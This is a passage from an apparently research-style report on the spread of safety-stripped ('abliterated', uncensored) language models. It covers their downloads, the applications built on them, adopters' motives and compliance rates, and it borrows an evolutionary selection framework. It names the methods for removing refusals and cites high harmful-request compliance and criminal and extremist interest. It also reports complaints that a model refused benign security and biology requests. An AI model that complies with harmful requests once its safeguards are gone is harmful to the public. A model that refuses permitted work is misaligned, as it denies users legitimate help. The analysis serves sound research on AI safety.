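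Downloads of stripped models seem to be more concentrated than downloads in general. In Longpre and colleagues' data, the top five developers account for 39.6% of downloads of models released in the year to August 2025, and the top 10 for 53.4%. Some of the gap could come from Sokhansanj's use of raw download counts, which overstate the dominance of a few publishers if cloud servers repeatedly download their popular stripped models. A small market also tends to be more concentrated than a large one that covers everything from image generators to speech recognition.

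### The conflict over quantised copies

Sokhansanj reports that quantised copies made up 47.5% of repositories but only 10.1% of downloads. He concludes that they represent "infrastructure rather than actual usage patterns" and that people mostly download models at full or nearly full precision. The download share is lower than one would expect from 10a Labs' argument that compressed copies, almost all of which are quantised, are what keeps stripped models available. Compressed copies far outnumber the originals in its survey.

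His own figures contradict this:

- All quantised copies together had 10.1% of 43.1 million downloads, or about 4.3 million.
- Copies in GGUF, the main format for consumer hardware, had 2.76 million.
- The largest redistributor alone had more than 9.2 million.

This redistributor publishes quantised copies, mainly in GGUF, and all seven of its models in Sokhansanj's test of unsafe requests were GGUF copies. It therefore can't have had more than twice as many downloads as all quantised copies combined, or more than three times as many as all GGUF copies.

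The 10.1% is probably too low because of how Sokhansanj identified quantised models. He looked for the number of bits per weight in each repository's name, tags and settings, and classified the model as full precision if he found none. Redistributors often put several versions of a model, with different numbers of bits, in one repository. The name then includes "GGUF" but no number of bits, as with all seven copies in the test. His method could easily have classified many of these repositories as full precision. He also reports that at least 53.5% of the repositories contained GGUF files, more than the 47.5% he classified as quantised in any format.

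Misclassification doesn't explain the 2.76 million, however, because that figure depends on the format, not the number of bits. It covers more than 4,500 of the 4,609 or so repositories with GGUF files, so it should include nearly all of the largest redistributor's copies. Sokhansanj may have used downloads from the past month for this part of the analysis and all-time downloads for the accounts. Hugging Face provides both, but nothing in the study confirms that he mixed them.

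If the 9.2 million figure is right and nearly all of those downloads were of quantised copies, such copies accounted for at least 21% of downloads. If the 10.1% excludes all of this redistributor's downloads, the share would be about 32%. It could be higher, because other leading accounts also specialise in converting models, and Sokhansanj's method may have misclassified some of their copies too.

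The platform-wide figures give only weak support to Sokhansanj's lower number. Longpre and colleagues found that quantised models had 12.2% of downloads in 2025, up from 3.8% in 2024, but this figure covers image generators and other kinds of model as well as language models. It also comes from a sample of the 200 most-downloaded models in each week, in which a redistributor with 1,593 repositories averaging 5,800 downloads each would hardly appear. In the same study, three organisations that mainly repackage models had over 22% of recent downloads.

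Raw download counts are also likely to understate how much people use quantised copies. These copies are designed for home computers, which keep the file, while full-precision models are better suited to cloud servers, which may download them repeatedly. The counts also omit Ollama's registry, a major source of models for home use. Some downloads of full-precision originals are by redistributors, who need them to make quantised copies.

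Sokhansanj's figures therefore show neither that repackaging is unimportant nor that most people use repackaged copies. 10a Labs' claim is mainly about availability, and could be true even if the 10.1% figure were correct. If Hugging Face removed an original, anyone could still get the model from a copy on another account, even one that almost nobody had downloaded before.

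## What adopters choose, and for what reasons

Download counts measure how often people download safety-stripped models, but not what they do with them. Some of the best evidence of how people use them comes from GitHub, where developers publish the code and instructions for applications that run on these models.

### Applications built on stripped models

10a Labs searched GitHub for the names of stripped models and for words and topics associated with them. The search returned 44,705 repositories, of which 1,643 were applications that use a stripped model, default to one or recommend one. About 37% of these applications were general-purpose chatbots, 16% were cybersecurity tools and 16% were tools for processing documents. Erotic role-play and storytelling made up 6%, and the rest included coding tools and specialised programs.

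Most of these applications probably have few users. Together they have about 11,600 GitHub stars, which users give to projects they like or want to find again. The 109 applications built on the most prolific producer's models have 4,264 of these stars, so the other applications average about five each.

10a Labs classed 411 of the applications (25%) as explicitly malicious and the other 75% as ambiguous, meaning they could serve legitimate or harmful purposes. It classed none as harmless. The malicious class covers hacking, fraud and malware, but also any content that specifically exploits the lack of safeguards, which could include legal erotic fiction.

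Lin and colleagues found a much lower share. Two security professionals read 1,045 GitHub repositories and identified 229 applications that used models without safeguards. They judged 14 of these (6%) malicious and described most as benign. All 14 were for erotic role-play or storytelling, so a more lenient view of erotic content doesn't explain the gap.

Part of the gap could come from the searches. Lin and colleagues searched only for the names of models, whereas 10a Labs also used 37 terms describing applications, which may have turned up more hacking tools. Some of Lin and colleagues' 229 applications also run on models that never had safeguards, so their developers may not have been looking for a stripped model. However, 10a Labs again relied on an AI model's unchecked labels. I trust the 6% more as a description of the applications Lin and colleagues examined, but it may be too low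 for stripped models in 2026.

### Ease of installation

10a Labs argues that the growth of these applications depends more on how easy stripped models are to install than on how many exist. Developers published about 30 new applications a month in mid-2024 and between 140 and 188 a month by late 2025. The rise began in mid-2025, several months before the release of the program that automated stripping, so the later surge in stripped models can't have started it. 10a Labs says the rise coincided with the maturing of Ollama, which 43% of the applications mention, compared with 14% for direct downloads from Hugging Face.

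One family of stripped models powers 499 of the applications, or 30%. It is available by default in Ollama's registry, so a developer can add it with one command. The most prolific producer's models power only 109 applications, even though other accounts have made about 1,800 compressed copies of them. The number of copies on Hugging Face is therefore a poor guide to how often developers build on a model.

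However, the growth of Ollama and the rise in applications are only correlated in time. 10a Labs doesn't report how many applications using ordinary models appeared over the same months. If those also grew about fivefold, the rise would have little to do with stripped models in particular. Growing interest in running models at home could also have caused both the rise in applications and Ollama's growth.

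The 30% figure has problems too. 10a Labs searched partly by model name, which makes it easier to find applications built on a well-known family than on an obscure one. The family's creator has also published 1,566 repositories on Hugging Face, so developers had many chances to find the models there. A better test would be whether applications using a model become more common after Ollama adds it to the registry, compared with those using a similar model that Ollama leaves out.

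Developers of commercial websites seem to choose differently. Lin and colleagues identified 52 web applications that run on models without safeguards. The most widely used model, offered by 18 of them, has a description that mentions erotic role-play and storytelling. A model from the family that leads on GitHub was in only six. In about 85% of the services for erotic role-play, erotic fiction or hacking, the developer chose a model whose description matched the service. A company that runs models on its own servers has less reason to care about one-command installation and can choose a model that suits its customers.

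In both cases, the developer often chooses for the users. For example, 110 of the applications in 10a Labs' survey mention the messaging service Telegram, where people can talk to a stripped model through a bot without installing anything or knowing which model it is.

### Evidence on motives

No published survey or interview study of people who use stripped models seems to exist. The models' developers can't observe these users either, because the models run on users' own computers and don't need the internet, as NPR points out in its May 2026 report on abliterated models. Evidence about users' motives comes from the labels on models, the applications people build, forum posts and remarks to journalists.

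The labels are the largest source of evidence. Lin and colleagues searched the tags and descriptions of their 11,598 models for words describing each model's purpose. A model could have several labels.

| Labelled use | Models |
|---|---|
| General uncensored content | 5,056 |
| Erotic and other adult role-play | 3,446 |
| Sexual content | 2,411 |
| Adult storytelling | 2,369 |
| Violent content | 832 |
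| Unrestricted coding | 807 |
| Offensive cybersecurity | 413 |
| Medical advice and anatomy | 390 |
| Hateful or insulting speech | 238 |
| Self-harm and mental health | 237 |

These figures show what the people who publish models expect others to want, but not what people do with the models after downloading them. They also count a model with many compressed copies many times.

#### Refusals of harmless requests

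People often complain that AI models refuse innocent requests. According to Gizmodo's *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model*, many customers complained in June 2026 that Anthropic's Fable 5 refused benign requests about cybersecurity and biology. A startup that sells access to stripped models seems to be targeting developers with this complaint.

Lin and colleagues make a similar argument about models labelled for coding, medical advice or offensive security. Questions in these fields are more likely to trigger refusals because they involve sensitive knowledge, so producers make models that will answer them. The document-processing tools in 10a Labs' survey may be another example. A program that summarises hundreds of files has no obvious need for forbidden content, but a refusal could interrupt it partway through. Alternatively, their developers may have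 used whichever model was easiest to install.

This motive is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect. Fable 5 is a closed model, and someone annoyed by its refusals could switch to an ordinary open-weight model that refuses less. The complaints are better evidence of why people leave a model than of why they choose a stripped one.

Some people object to refusals in principle as well as to particular ones. The developer of the automated stripping program told NPR that a very small group of companies decides what is acceptable, and that this creates a "stifling intellectual climate". But he makes a tool for producers, and adopters may not share his reasons.

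#### Fiction and role-play

Erotic and other adult role-play is the most common specific use in the labels, and it is even more prominent among the web applications. Of the 52 that Lin and colleagues identified, 37 offered erotic role-play and eight offered erotic storytelling, compared with 10 for hacking and malicious code. These numbers probably overstate role-play's share, because two of the seven directories searched list only erotic chatbots, and the researchers included everything in those two.

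People also pay for it. One erotic role-play service had over 14,000 active users and charged between $19.99 and $99.99 a month. Lin and colleagues found 183 accounts on its discussion server whose owners said they had paid. This is a minimum, since most subscribers would have no reason to mention paying. Some of the demand is for illegal or abusive material. The service had hosted role-play prompts associated with child sexual abuse, and after it began removing them, some users wrote new ones to get around the rules.

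Erotic applications are much rarer on GitHub, where 10a Labs found 92, averaging only 3.7 stars each. The two surveys' findings about demand may still be compatible, because GitHub is mainly a site for programmers, and someone who wants to chat with a fictional character would probably look for a finished service.

#### Privacy

A model that runs at home sends nothing to a provider, so nobody else can read or log the conversation. Sokhansanj adds in *Uncensored AI in the Wild* that people can avoid download tracking by getting a model from a third party that doesn't require a login.

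But an unmodified open-weight model is just as private, so privacy can explain why someone prefers a local model to a closed one, but not why they prefer a stripped model to the original. Privacy would matter most to people who want to ask something that a normal model would refuse and that they would not want a company to see. They could include patients and novelists as well as criminals, and there are no figures for how many of each there are.

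#### Security testing

The 257 cybersecurity tools in 10a Labs' survey show that many developers want stripped models for cybersecurity. Security teams often attack their own systems to find weaknesses (red-teaming), and a model that refuses to write an attack is of limited use to them. The head of Alice, an AI security company, told NPR that cybersecurity research and catching criminals are legitimate uses. A counterterrorism researcher said police might use a stripped model to simulate possible attacks.

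Cybersecurity professionals disagree about whether they need such models. SC Media's *Abliteration.ai launches service for uncensored AI models* reports that some cybersecurity firms find them valuable for advanced red-teaming, while others prefer to retrain existing models themselves. The number of tools doesn't show how many are for defence, because the same program can be used to test a system with the owner's permission or to attack it without it.

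#### Crime

Lin and colleagues searched three underground forums for the names of models without safeguards and found 32 relevant listings. About 20 advertised applications for purposes such as erotic role-play, hacking and writing malicious code. In the other 12 or so, experienced users explained how to build a private alternative to the chatbots that criminals sell to each other, so saving money seems to be part of the appeal. NPR describes a similar exchange on a cybercrime forum, where one user wanted an AI model to help with scam calls and another recommended the automated stripping program.

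This is good evidence that some criminals want these models, but 32 listings are weak evidence of how many use them. The search would have missed anyone who didn't name a model. Criminals also don't always need a stripped model. Two of the applications were advertised as running on GPT-J, an early model that never had safeguards to remove.

#### Extremism

The evidence on terrorist use is weaker. NPR cites a Counter Extremism Project report that someone in a pro-ISIS chat room claimed to have used an "uncensored" model to research explosives for an attack. The claim is unverified. AI has reportedly assisted in more than 30 terrorist plots or attacks, but that count covers AI tools in general and doesn't show how many cases involved stripped models.

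Extremists can also get help from ordinary models by lying. In a test of 27 models, nearly all with their refusals intact, the models complied with 17% of terrorism-related requests when the stated purpose was harmful and 42% when it was research. Of the two stripped models in the test, one complied with 89% of all requests and the other with 100%. A stripped model is therefore more dependable for an extremist, and running it at home leaves no record with a provider. Extremists may use stripped models more in future for these reasons, but the advantages don't show that such use is common now.

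### What stripping costs in capability

Sokhansanj reports in *Uncensored AI in the Wild* that, in earlier research, removing refusals did not substantially reduce models' performance on general tasks. If it had made them much worse, adopters would have less reason to choose stripped models.

Results for one popular model mostly support this. Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B scores 84.4% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in subjects from mathematics to history. An abliterated version with about 216,000 downloads scores 83.8%. The difference is small enough to be noise, and few adopters would notice it.

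The abliterated version does worse on TruthfulQA, a test made up of questions that many people get wrong, such as whether juice fasts detoxify the body. The original picks the right answer to 329 of the 817 questions (40.3%), and the abliterated version to 282 (34.5%). Under a second scoring method, the score falls from 58.3% to 51.4%. This may be because abliteration makes a model more agreeable and therefore more likely to repeat popular beliefs, but nobody has tested this on these two models. The loss matters more to someone seeking medical advice than to someone writing fiction.

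These results come from a single pair of models. The producer calls the method crude, so a more careful edit might degrade the model less. Multiple-choice tests also don't show whether a model has become worse at writing code or holding a long conversation.

What adopters get in return is easier to measure. Lin and colleagues compared models without safeguards with the models they came from:

| How the model was made | Harmful requests answered by the parent | Harmful requests answered by the new model |
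|---|---|---|
| Training or retraining | 20.6% | 77.6% |
| Abliteration | 12.5% | 68.0% |
| Merging | 62.5% | 65.8% |
| Compression | 71.9% | 68.1% |

Retraining raised compliance by 57 percentage points and abliteration by 56, so adopters seem to lose little compliance by choosing an abliterated model over a retrained one. Compressed copies complied slightly less often than the models they were made from, so people who run them at home still get most of the increase.

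Some adopters can also make up for a weaker model by using a second one. Sokhansanj cites researchers who created basic malware with a stripped model and then improved it with a more capable model that still had its safeguards.

### Access through a company

Running a model at home requires a suitable computer and some technical skill. Companies can remove both obstacles by running the model themselves and selling access through a website or an API, which lets other programs send requests to the model.

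Companies were selling access to safety-stripped models, but mostly inside finished products rather than through general resellers. Lin and colleagues identified 52 web applications that together ran 98 different models without safeguards, and about 71% of the applications charged for credits or subscriptions. In October 2025, Sokhansanj later found one stripped model among 529 on a large reseller and took this as a sign that selling access was rare, but the earlier findings suggest that a reseller was the wrong place to look.

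By 2026, companies were also openly selling access to stripped models. Featherless, which hosts open-weight models, listed 781 models under its "uncensored" filter in mid-2026. This figure can't be compared directly with the one in 529, because the two companies have different kinds of catalogue and some of the 781 models may never have been stripped.

The company that commissioned a stripped model from an established producer offers 144 models, including ordinary ones from the leading developers. According to 10a Labs, the company charges $0.20 per million tokens (short pieces of text) sent to its uncensored text model and $0.50 per million for one designed for role-play. At least 77 GitHub repositories use the company's API or the model it commissioned.

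The startup that Gizmodo described went further in September 2026, when it launched a stripped version of GLM-5.3, a model the Chinese company Z.ai had released the month before. The company says its version will do offensive security work that other models refuse. SC Media reports that one of the founders told TechCrunch the aim is to help defenders "move as fast as possible". According to Gizmodo, the model still won't write about child sexual abuse or self-harm. Customers can add their own restrictions, but the company has not yet introduced robust identity checks.

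When a stripped model is hosted, the company running the service chooses to offer it, and that one decision can bring the model to thousands of people, many of whom might never have downloaded one. The erotic role-play service with 14,000 users gave its stripped models new names, which Lin and colleagues interpret as an attempt to hide where the models came from. Users could choose among the models the service offered, but not based on who had made them or how.

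A hosted model is also less private than a local one. The startup promises on its website, *OpenAI-Compatible Uncensored LLM API*, not to keep anything that customers send or receive, but customers have to trust it to keep that promise.

A hosted model can gain users without producing more copies. The startup doesn't offer its modified weights for download, according to Fame Systems' *Startup Strips Refusal Behavior From AI Models and Profits From It* (2026), so nobody else can compress, merge or post them elsewhere. The commissioned model is publicly available, and other people have already copied it many times. If both companies closed, the startup's customers would lose access to its version of GLM-5.3, but anyone could still use and copy the commissioned model.

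## Whether popularity shows selection for missing safeguards

Safety-stripped models have become more numerous, and some are popular, but neither fact shows that people choose them because the models don't refuse requests. Adopters may prefer such models. Or producers may be stripping more models regardless of demand, or people may be downloading what others have already downloaded, which would make some stripped models popular by luck. Only if adopters prefer models that don't refuse would missing refusals be an advantage, as faster division is for a tumour cell.

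### The Price equation

In the early 1970s, the population geneticist George Price devised an equation that splits evolutionary change into two parts. One part arises because some variants leave more copies than others, and the other because copies differ from their originals.

Suppose each model in a population has a trait z, such as the share of unsafe requests it complies with, and leaves w copies. Write Δz for the average difference between a model's copies and the model itself. The average trait in the population then changes by

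Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) / w̄ + E(w · Δz) / w̄

Here w̄ is the average number of copies per model, and E means the average over all the models. Cov(w, z) is the covariance of w and z, which is positive if models with a higher z tend to leave more copies. The part containing the covariance is the selection term, and the rest is the transmission term, which is zero if every copy is exact. When a producer strips an intact model, the change counts in the transmission term because the derivative differs from its parent.

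An invented example shows how the two combine. It starts with 90 intact models that each comply with 19% of unsafe requests and 10 stripped models that each comply with 80%. These rates are roughly the averages in *Uncensored AI in the Wild*. Each intact model leaves one copy, and each stripped model leaves 1.5 on average. Producers strip 5% of the intact models' copies. For simplicity, the copies replace the originals.

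| | Models before | Copies per model | Models after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 90 | 1 | 85.5 |
| Stripped | 10 | 1.5 | 19.5 |

The 19.5 stripped models are 15 copies of stripped models and 4.5 copies of intact models that producers stripped. The calculation goes as follows:

- The average number of copies is w̄ = 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 1.5 = 1.05.
- Average compliance at the start is 0.9 × 0.19 + 0.1 × 0.80 = 0.251.
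- The covariance is the average of w × z minus the product of the two averages, or 0.291 − 1.05 × 0.251 = 0.02745. Dividing by 1.05 gives a selection term of about 0.026.
- Stripping adds 0.61 to a copy's compliance and happens to 5% of the copies of intact models, so E(w · Δz) = 0.9 × 0.05 × 0.61 = 0.02745. Dividing by 1.05 again gives about 0.026.

Average compliance therefore rises from 0.251 to 0.303, with selection and stripping contributing equally. Someone who only counted models would see the stripped share go from 10% to 18.6%, but could not tell how much of that increase came from selection and how much from stripping. The share would have risen by the same amount if producers had stripped no copies and each already stripped model had left 2.05 copies, or if all models had left the same number of copies and producers had stripped 9.5% of the intact models' copies.

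The proportion of copies can't show selection for missing safeguards either. In the survey by 10a Labs, compressed copies far outnumber original stripped models, but this doesn't show that copying matters more than production. In the invented case, 15 of the 19.5 stripped models are copies of stripped models, yet selection accounts for only half the change, because most of those 15 copies would have existed even if stripped models had no advantage. To calculate the selection term for real models, one would need to know how many copies a comparable intact model gets, and 10a Labs counted only copies of stripped ones. If people copy intact derivatives just as often, the copying shows no selection.

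Timing gives some help. Automated stripping increased transmission, but applications built on stripped models were already becoming more common by then.

The equation is also only accounting and doesn't identify causes. Producers may strip more models because they know people want stripped models, as when a company commissions one. Adopters' preference would then show up in the transmission term, so a small selection term would not prove that demand was unimportant.

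### Changes that go in one direction

Models do seem to change in consistent directions as people build on them. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, the study of 1.86 million models, found that siblings (models retrained from the same parent) are more alike than parent and child. Random changes would produce the opposite, because each sibling would differ from the parent only by its own changes, but from the other sibling by both sets. Siblings can be closer to each other than to the parent only if many of their changes are the same.

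The researchers measured this by comparing the models' metadata, the tags for things such as a model's licence, language and task. They converted each model's metadata into a list of word frequencies, gave rare words more weight and calculated how similar the lists were. Five other similarity measures, some using the models' descriptions, led to the same general conclusions.

Licences also tend to change in a consistent direction. About 15% of 320,065 parent-child pairs had different licences. The researchers could order the 20 most common licences so that 84% of the changes went the same way, mostly from restrictive licences to permissive ones. If the changes were random, no order would capture much more than half of them. For example, the licence for Google's Gemma models prohibits sexually explicit uses and requires anyone who passes on a derivative to include the same terms. When a derivative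 of Gemma has a different licence, it is most often Apache 2.0 or MIT, which contain no such conditions. The researchers suggest that developers want openness more than they fear legal enforcement.

These results concern the transmission term, and they make it plausible that many people also remove refusals for similar reasons. But the study didn't measure refusals, and a model with a permissive licence can still refuse as often as its parent.

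Some of the similarity between siblings may also come from shared software rather than from what anyone wanted. About 30% of derivative models have descriptions that mention automatic generation, and if two people retrain a model with the same software, the software may fill in much of the same text in both descriptions. The comparison of siblings also left out merges and quantised copies, and quantised copies make up most of the stripped models on Hugging Face.

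*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* also found that the ten largest families of models grew along S-shaped curves. A clone with a constant advantage follows such a curve too, but the resemblance is weak evidence of selection. A family would also grow slowly, then quickly, then level off if news of its base model spread from person to person and interest faded when a newer one came out. The curves also measure different quantities, since a clone's curve shows its share of a population and these show the number of models in a family.

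### Selection of and selection for

Even a positive selection term would not show what adopters were choosing. In *The Nature of Selection* (1984), the philosopher Elliott Sober explains the problem with a children's toy, a closed tube containing balls of several sizes and internal shelves whose holes get smaller towards the bottom. All balls of the same size have the same colour, and the smallest are green. When a child shakes the tube, only the green balls reach the bottom. This is selection *of* green balls but selection *for* small size, because colour made no difference to which balls got through.

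The covariance in the Price equation would be positive for greenness as well as for smallness. Similarly, stripped models could be copied more often because they are small enough for a laptop or come in a convenient format. There would then be selection of stripped models but not selection for missing refusals, which would be like a passenger mutation.

The redistributor who searched for words associated with uncensoring selected models by their label. That search would have missed a stripped model with an ordinary name and led the redistributor to copy an intact one described as "uncensored". The copying still made stripped models more common, because most models with the label are stripped. A developer who installs whichever model Ollama offers by default is selecting models by their placement.

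Across Hugging Face as a whole, popular models tend to have more detailed descriptions. *Learning From the Best* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studied 66,909 models that were at least six months old and had at least two likes. It compared the top 10% with the bottom 80%, once by monthly downloads and once by likes. The descriptions of the most downloaded models had a median of 451 words, against 234 for the bottom 80%, and included more code examples and more links to papers and code.

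Wu and colleagues then trained a program to tell popular models from unpopular ones using 26 features of their presentation and format, including description length and file size. Given one model of each kind, the program would rank the more downloaded one higher about 86% of the time. None of the features measured how well a model worked or whether it refused requests.

The study doesn't show that a longer description makes a model popular. Well-known companies may write longer descriptions and attract downloads anyway, and the study did not control for a publisher's reputation. People may also add to a description after a model becomes popular and users start asking questions. The program did much worse when trained on one type of publisher, such as companies, and tested on another. The features associated with popularity in a company's official release may therefore not be the same for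 a hobbyist's stripped model.

The results also depend on the measure of popularity. Quantised copies made up 31.1% of the less liked models but 14.7% of the most liked, while the difference in downloads was negligible. Wu and colleagues suggest that people treat these copies as convenient versions of models they already know and don't bother to like them separately. If so, counting likes would understate the popularity of stripped models, most of which are quantised copies.

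I think the best evidence of selection for missing refusals is that people download abliterated models at all. Abliteration is meant to change only refusals, and the original is usually free on the same platform. The abliterated version of Qwen3.5-27B is popular even though it did worse than the original on TruthfulQA. Someone who picks it by name presumably wants a model that doesn't refuse. Some downloads will be automatic or out of curiosity, and some people may want to avoid the original developer's login requirement, but these reasons seem unlikely to explain most downloads.

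However, a real preference for stripped models may not make them steadily more common. If one adopter in 20 wants a model without refusals and the rest don't, stripped models may rise to about 5% of adoptions and then stop. The selection term would be positive during the rise and zero afterwards. A mutant cell that divides faster than its neighbours can keep increasing its share as long as its advantage lasts.

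### Random copying

A variant can also become popular without anyone preferring it. *Random Drift and Culture Change* (Bentley, Hahn and Shennan, 2004) describes a model in which each person copies a variant from someone chosen at random, except for a small fraction of people who invent a new one. A variant's chance of being copied depends only on how common it already is. In this model, most variants stay rare or disappear, while a few become extremely common, although none is better than the rest.

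The random-copying model produces a distribution close to a power law, in which a few variants account for a large share of the total. Bentley, Hahn and Shennan found distributions of this kind in first names, archaeological pottery and technology patents. Downloads of stripped models are similarly concentrated in a few accounts. This concentration is only weak evidence of random copying, because differences in quality or reputation can also produce it.

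Random copying complicates the Price equation because w counts every copy a model left, including any it got by luck. In the invented case, the stripped models left 15 of the 105 copies. If people had instead picked a model at random for each copy, the stripped models would have left 10.5 copies on average, with about a 10% chance of leaving 15 or more. If people favoured models that others had already copied, early luck would build on itself and raise that chance.

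This is why fitness is an expected rate rather than a count of copies. Luck should favor stripped models in some families and intact models in others. If stripped models gained on intact ones in one family after another, luck would become an implausible explanation.

### The music-market experiment

Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) tested the effect of imitation directly in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*. They set up a website where 14,341 participants could listen to, rate and download 48 songs by unknown bands. They assigned participants at random either to an independent group, who saw only the names of the songs and bands, or to one of eight "worlds". People in a world also saw how many times others in it had downloaded each song.

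All eight worlds started with the same songs and no downloads, but they ended up with different rankings. One song that came 26th in the independent group finished first in one world and 40th in another. If people had simply chosen the songs they liked, the rankings should have been similar. Downloads were also more unequal in these worlds than in the independent group. Quality, as judged by the independent group's choices, still mattered, since the best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well.

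In one version of the experiment, the songs appeared in a grid in random order. In the other, the worlds' songs appeared in a single column with the most downloaded at the top, which made success more unequal and harder to predict. Hugging Face is more like the second version, because it displays downloads and likes and lets users sort models by either. Which stripped model has the most downloads may therefore depend heavily on which one got ahead early.

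The comparison has limits. Participants knew nothing about the songs beforehand, whereas adopters can read a model's description or ask for recommendations on a forum. More importantly, imitation explains how people choose among stripped models better than it explains why they want one at all. Someone who types "uncensored" into the search box has decided to look for a stripped model before seeing any download counts.

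Producers may also imitate one another. If people strip a new base model because they saw others strip earlier ones, imitation increases the number of stripped models through the transmission term, even if few people download them.

### Whether popular models are the better ones

If adopters were good at finding the best models, popular derivatives should perform better than obscure ones. The available studies suggest that popularity is only loosely related to measured performance. *Model Hubs and Beyond* (2025) found only weak or very weak correlations between the two.

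Kahana, Horwitz and Hoshen (2026), in *Discovering Hidden Gems in Model Repositories*, made a more closely matched comparison. They tested over 2,000 models from four families and compared each model only with others from the same base, so that size and running costs were the same. The test had 2,500 questions on subjects including mathematics, coding and general knowledge. They looked for "hidden gems", which they defined as models that:

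- were outside the top 1% of their family by downloads
- were in the top 1% by score
- scored higher than every model in the top 1% by downloads

Every family had hidden gems, rarely downloaded models that outperformed the popular ones. In the Llama-3.1-8B family, one such model answered 96.0% of the mathematics questions correctly, compared with 83.2% for the best popular model. More than 90% of the hidden gems had no documentation of the relevant strengths, so adopters had little chance of finding them.

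Some of the gems may owe their position to luck, because the best of several hundred models on any test probably happened to get questions that suited it. In one of the two Qwen families, the overall improvement was 0.8 percentage points, about the size of the sampling error for a test with 2,500 questions. The improvements of 3.4 points for Llama and 14.0 for Mistral are harder to attribute to luck.

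The study also doesn't show that popularity is unrelated to quality. The best official version of Llama-3.1-8B ranked 41st in its family, while a randomly picked model ranked about 271st on average. That average implies a family of roughly 540, so the official version was better than about nine in ten of its relatives. Since official releases dominate downloads, the study mainly compares obscure derivatives with official models, and provides less evidence about whether popular derivatives are better than obscure ones.

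Kahana and colleagues did not test whether models refused requests. Adopters may be better at finding models that lack refusals than at finding capable ones, because they know roughly what to expect from a model with "abliterated" in its name but can't judge a model's mathematical ability from its name. Selection for missing refusals could therefore be effective even if selection for performance is not.

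### A test that would decide

To find out whether missing refusals make models more popular, researchers would need to compare models that differ in little else. They could take 20 base models and find or create two derivatives of each, one with refusals removed and one with them intact. The two would need to be released at the same time and have the same size and format, equally good descriptions, publishers of similar reputation and the same placement on Hugging Face and Ollama.

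The intact derivative would have to be something people had a reason to download, such as a quantised copy. Otherwise, people who wanted an intact model would get it from the original developer, and the stripped derivative would get more downloads simply because it had no equivalent elsewhere. Even with quantised copies, the researchers would have to allow for other people's copies of the same intact model.

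The researchers would then record weekly downloads, along with the copies and applications that other people made. If adopters had no preference, the stripped model should come out ahead in about half of the 20 pairs, with only about a 2% chance of doing so in 15 or more. The early weeks would provide the best evidence of preference, because the download counts would not yet differ enough for people to follow them. A small early gap that later widened would suggest that imitation was adding to any preference.

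This would not separate the effect of the missing refusals from the effect of the label. To do that, researchers would have to describe some intact models as uncensored or give stripped ones ordinary names, which would deceive the people who downloaded them. Creating new stripped models for the test would also put more of them into circulation. Both problems are good reasons to start with existing models.

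One possible source of evidence is the redistributor who converts models of all kinds and so probably doesn't favour stripped ones. Comparing the redistributor's stripped and intact models from the same base and month would keep the publisher the same and the format similar. The models' original makers would still differ, so this would not be a randomised experiment.

Longpre and colleagues have released some of the necessary data, weekly download histories for 851,000 models. But the histories stop in August 2025, before the automated stripping program appeared. They also leave out rarely downloaded models, so many unsuccessful derivatives would be missing. If stripped and intact models are left out at different rates, comparing those that remain would be misleading.

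No published study seems to have run such a test. Kahana and colleagues matched models by base but did not measure refusals or follow adoption over time. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* measured refusals in 20 stripped models, but these came from many different bases and publishers.

An easier check would be to test many stripped versions of one base model and see whether those that refuse least have the most downloads. A clear relationship would support selection for missing refusals. Finding no relationship would be harder to interpret, because adopters usually can't tell how often a model refuses until they have downloaded it, and may be choosing by the label.

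## Whether human choice counts as breeding or as natural selection

If adopters prefer models that don't refuse, then safety-stripped models meet Lewontin's conditions for natural selection. Racehorses also meet these conditions, but nobody expects them to evolve as wild horses do. Philosophers, biologists and AI researchers disagree about whether selection through people's choices has the same results as selection in the wild. They mainly discuss future AI systems that might seek power for themselves, but they now also discuss open-weight models.

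### Methodical and unconscious selection

Charles Darwin began *On the Origin of Species* (1859) with domestic animals and plants because his readers already knew that breeders could change them. *The Selfish Machine?*, by the philosophers Boudry and Friederich, describes how he then led readers by stages to selection in nature. In methodical selection, a breeder has a goal, such as a pigeon with a fuller tail, and mates the birds that come closest to it. In unconscious selection, people keep the animals or plants they like, without meaning to change the breed. Darwin's example was a man who keeps pointers and breeds from his best dogs. If enough owners do this for long enough, the breed changes anyway. In natural selection, the same process happens without anyone choosing.

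Stripped models undergo both kinds of human selection. The company that commissioned one from an established producer had a goal, like the pigeon breeder. Most adopters are more like the owner of the pointers. Someone who downloads an abliterated model for help writing a violent novel isn't trying to make such models more common.

However, a downloaded model usually stays on a disk, whereas the owner's favourite dogs have puppies. An adopter's choice leads to more copies only indirectly, for example by raising a download count that other people see or by adding to the requests on a redistributor's page. Unconscious selection by adopters therefore depends on how the people who make the copies respond. A redistributor who takes requests responds directly to adopters' choices, while one who converts nearly every model hardly responds to them at all.

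### Degrees of Darwinian evolution

Lewontin's conditions sort cases into those that count as natural selection and those that don't. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, in *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection* (2009), instead asks how closely a case resembles the clearest examples, and he places cases along several dimensions. Boudry and Friederich apply his approach to AI, and argue that the most important dimension is how far intelligent agents direct the process. Stripped models differ from the clearest examples in several ways:

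| Dimension | Clearest cases of natural selection | Stripped models |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of copying | High, with occasional errors | Exact for downloads, with small changes from quantisation |
| Source of variation | Undirected and mostly small changes | Deliberate changes, often large |
| Inheritance | From one or two parents | Usually from one model, but merges can combine several |
| Reason for success | The individual's own traits | Partly the model's traits, partly its label, publisher and placement |
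| Selector | None | People with their own aims |

Whether a model's popularity reflects selection depends mostly on why it is popular. If two accounts post the same file and one copy gets a hundred times as many downloads, the weights can't explain the difference, because they are identical. Godfrey-Smith considers a population less Darwinian the more its members' success depends on external circumstances rather than their own traits.

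Stripped models are therefore a marginal case of natural selection in Godfrey-Smith's terms, so conclusions drawn from wild populations may not apply to them. Selection among them can still be strong and fast, since breeders can change a crop faster than nature does.

### Scaffolded reproducers

Godfrey-Smith also distinguishes three kinds of reproducer. A bacterium is a simple reproducer because it copies itself with its own machinery. A dog is a collective reproducer because it consists of cells that can themselves reproduce. A virus is a scaffolded reproducer because it is copied by outside machinery, that of the cell it infects. A model file is also a scaffolded reproducer, and its scaffold includes hosting platforms, conversion software and the people who use them.

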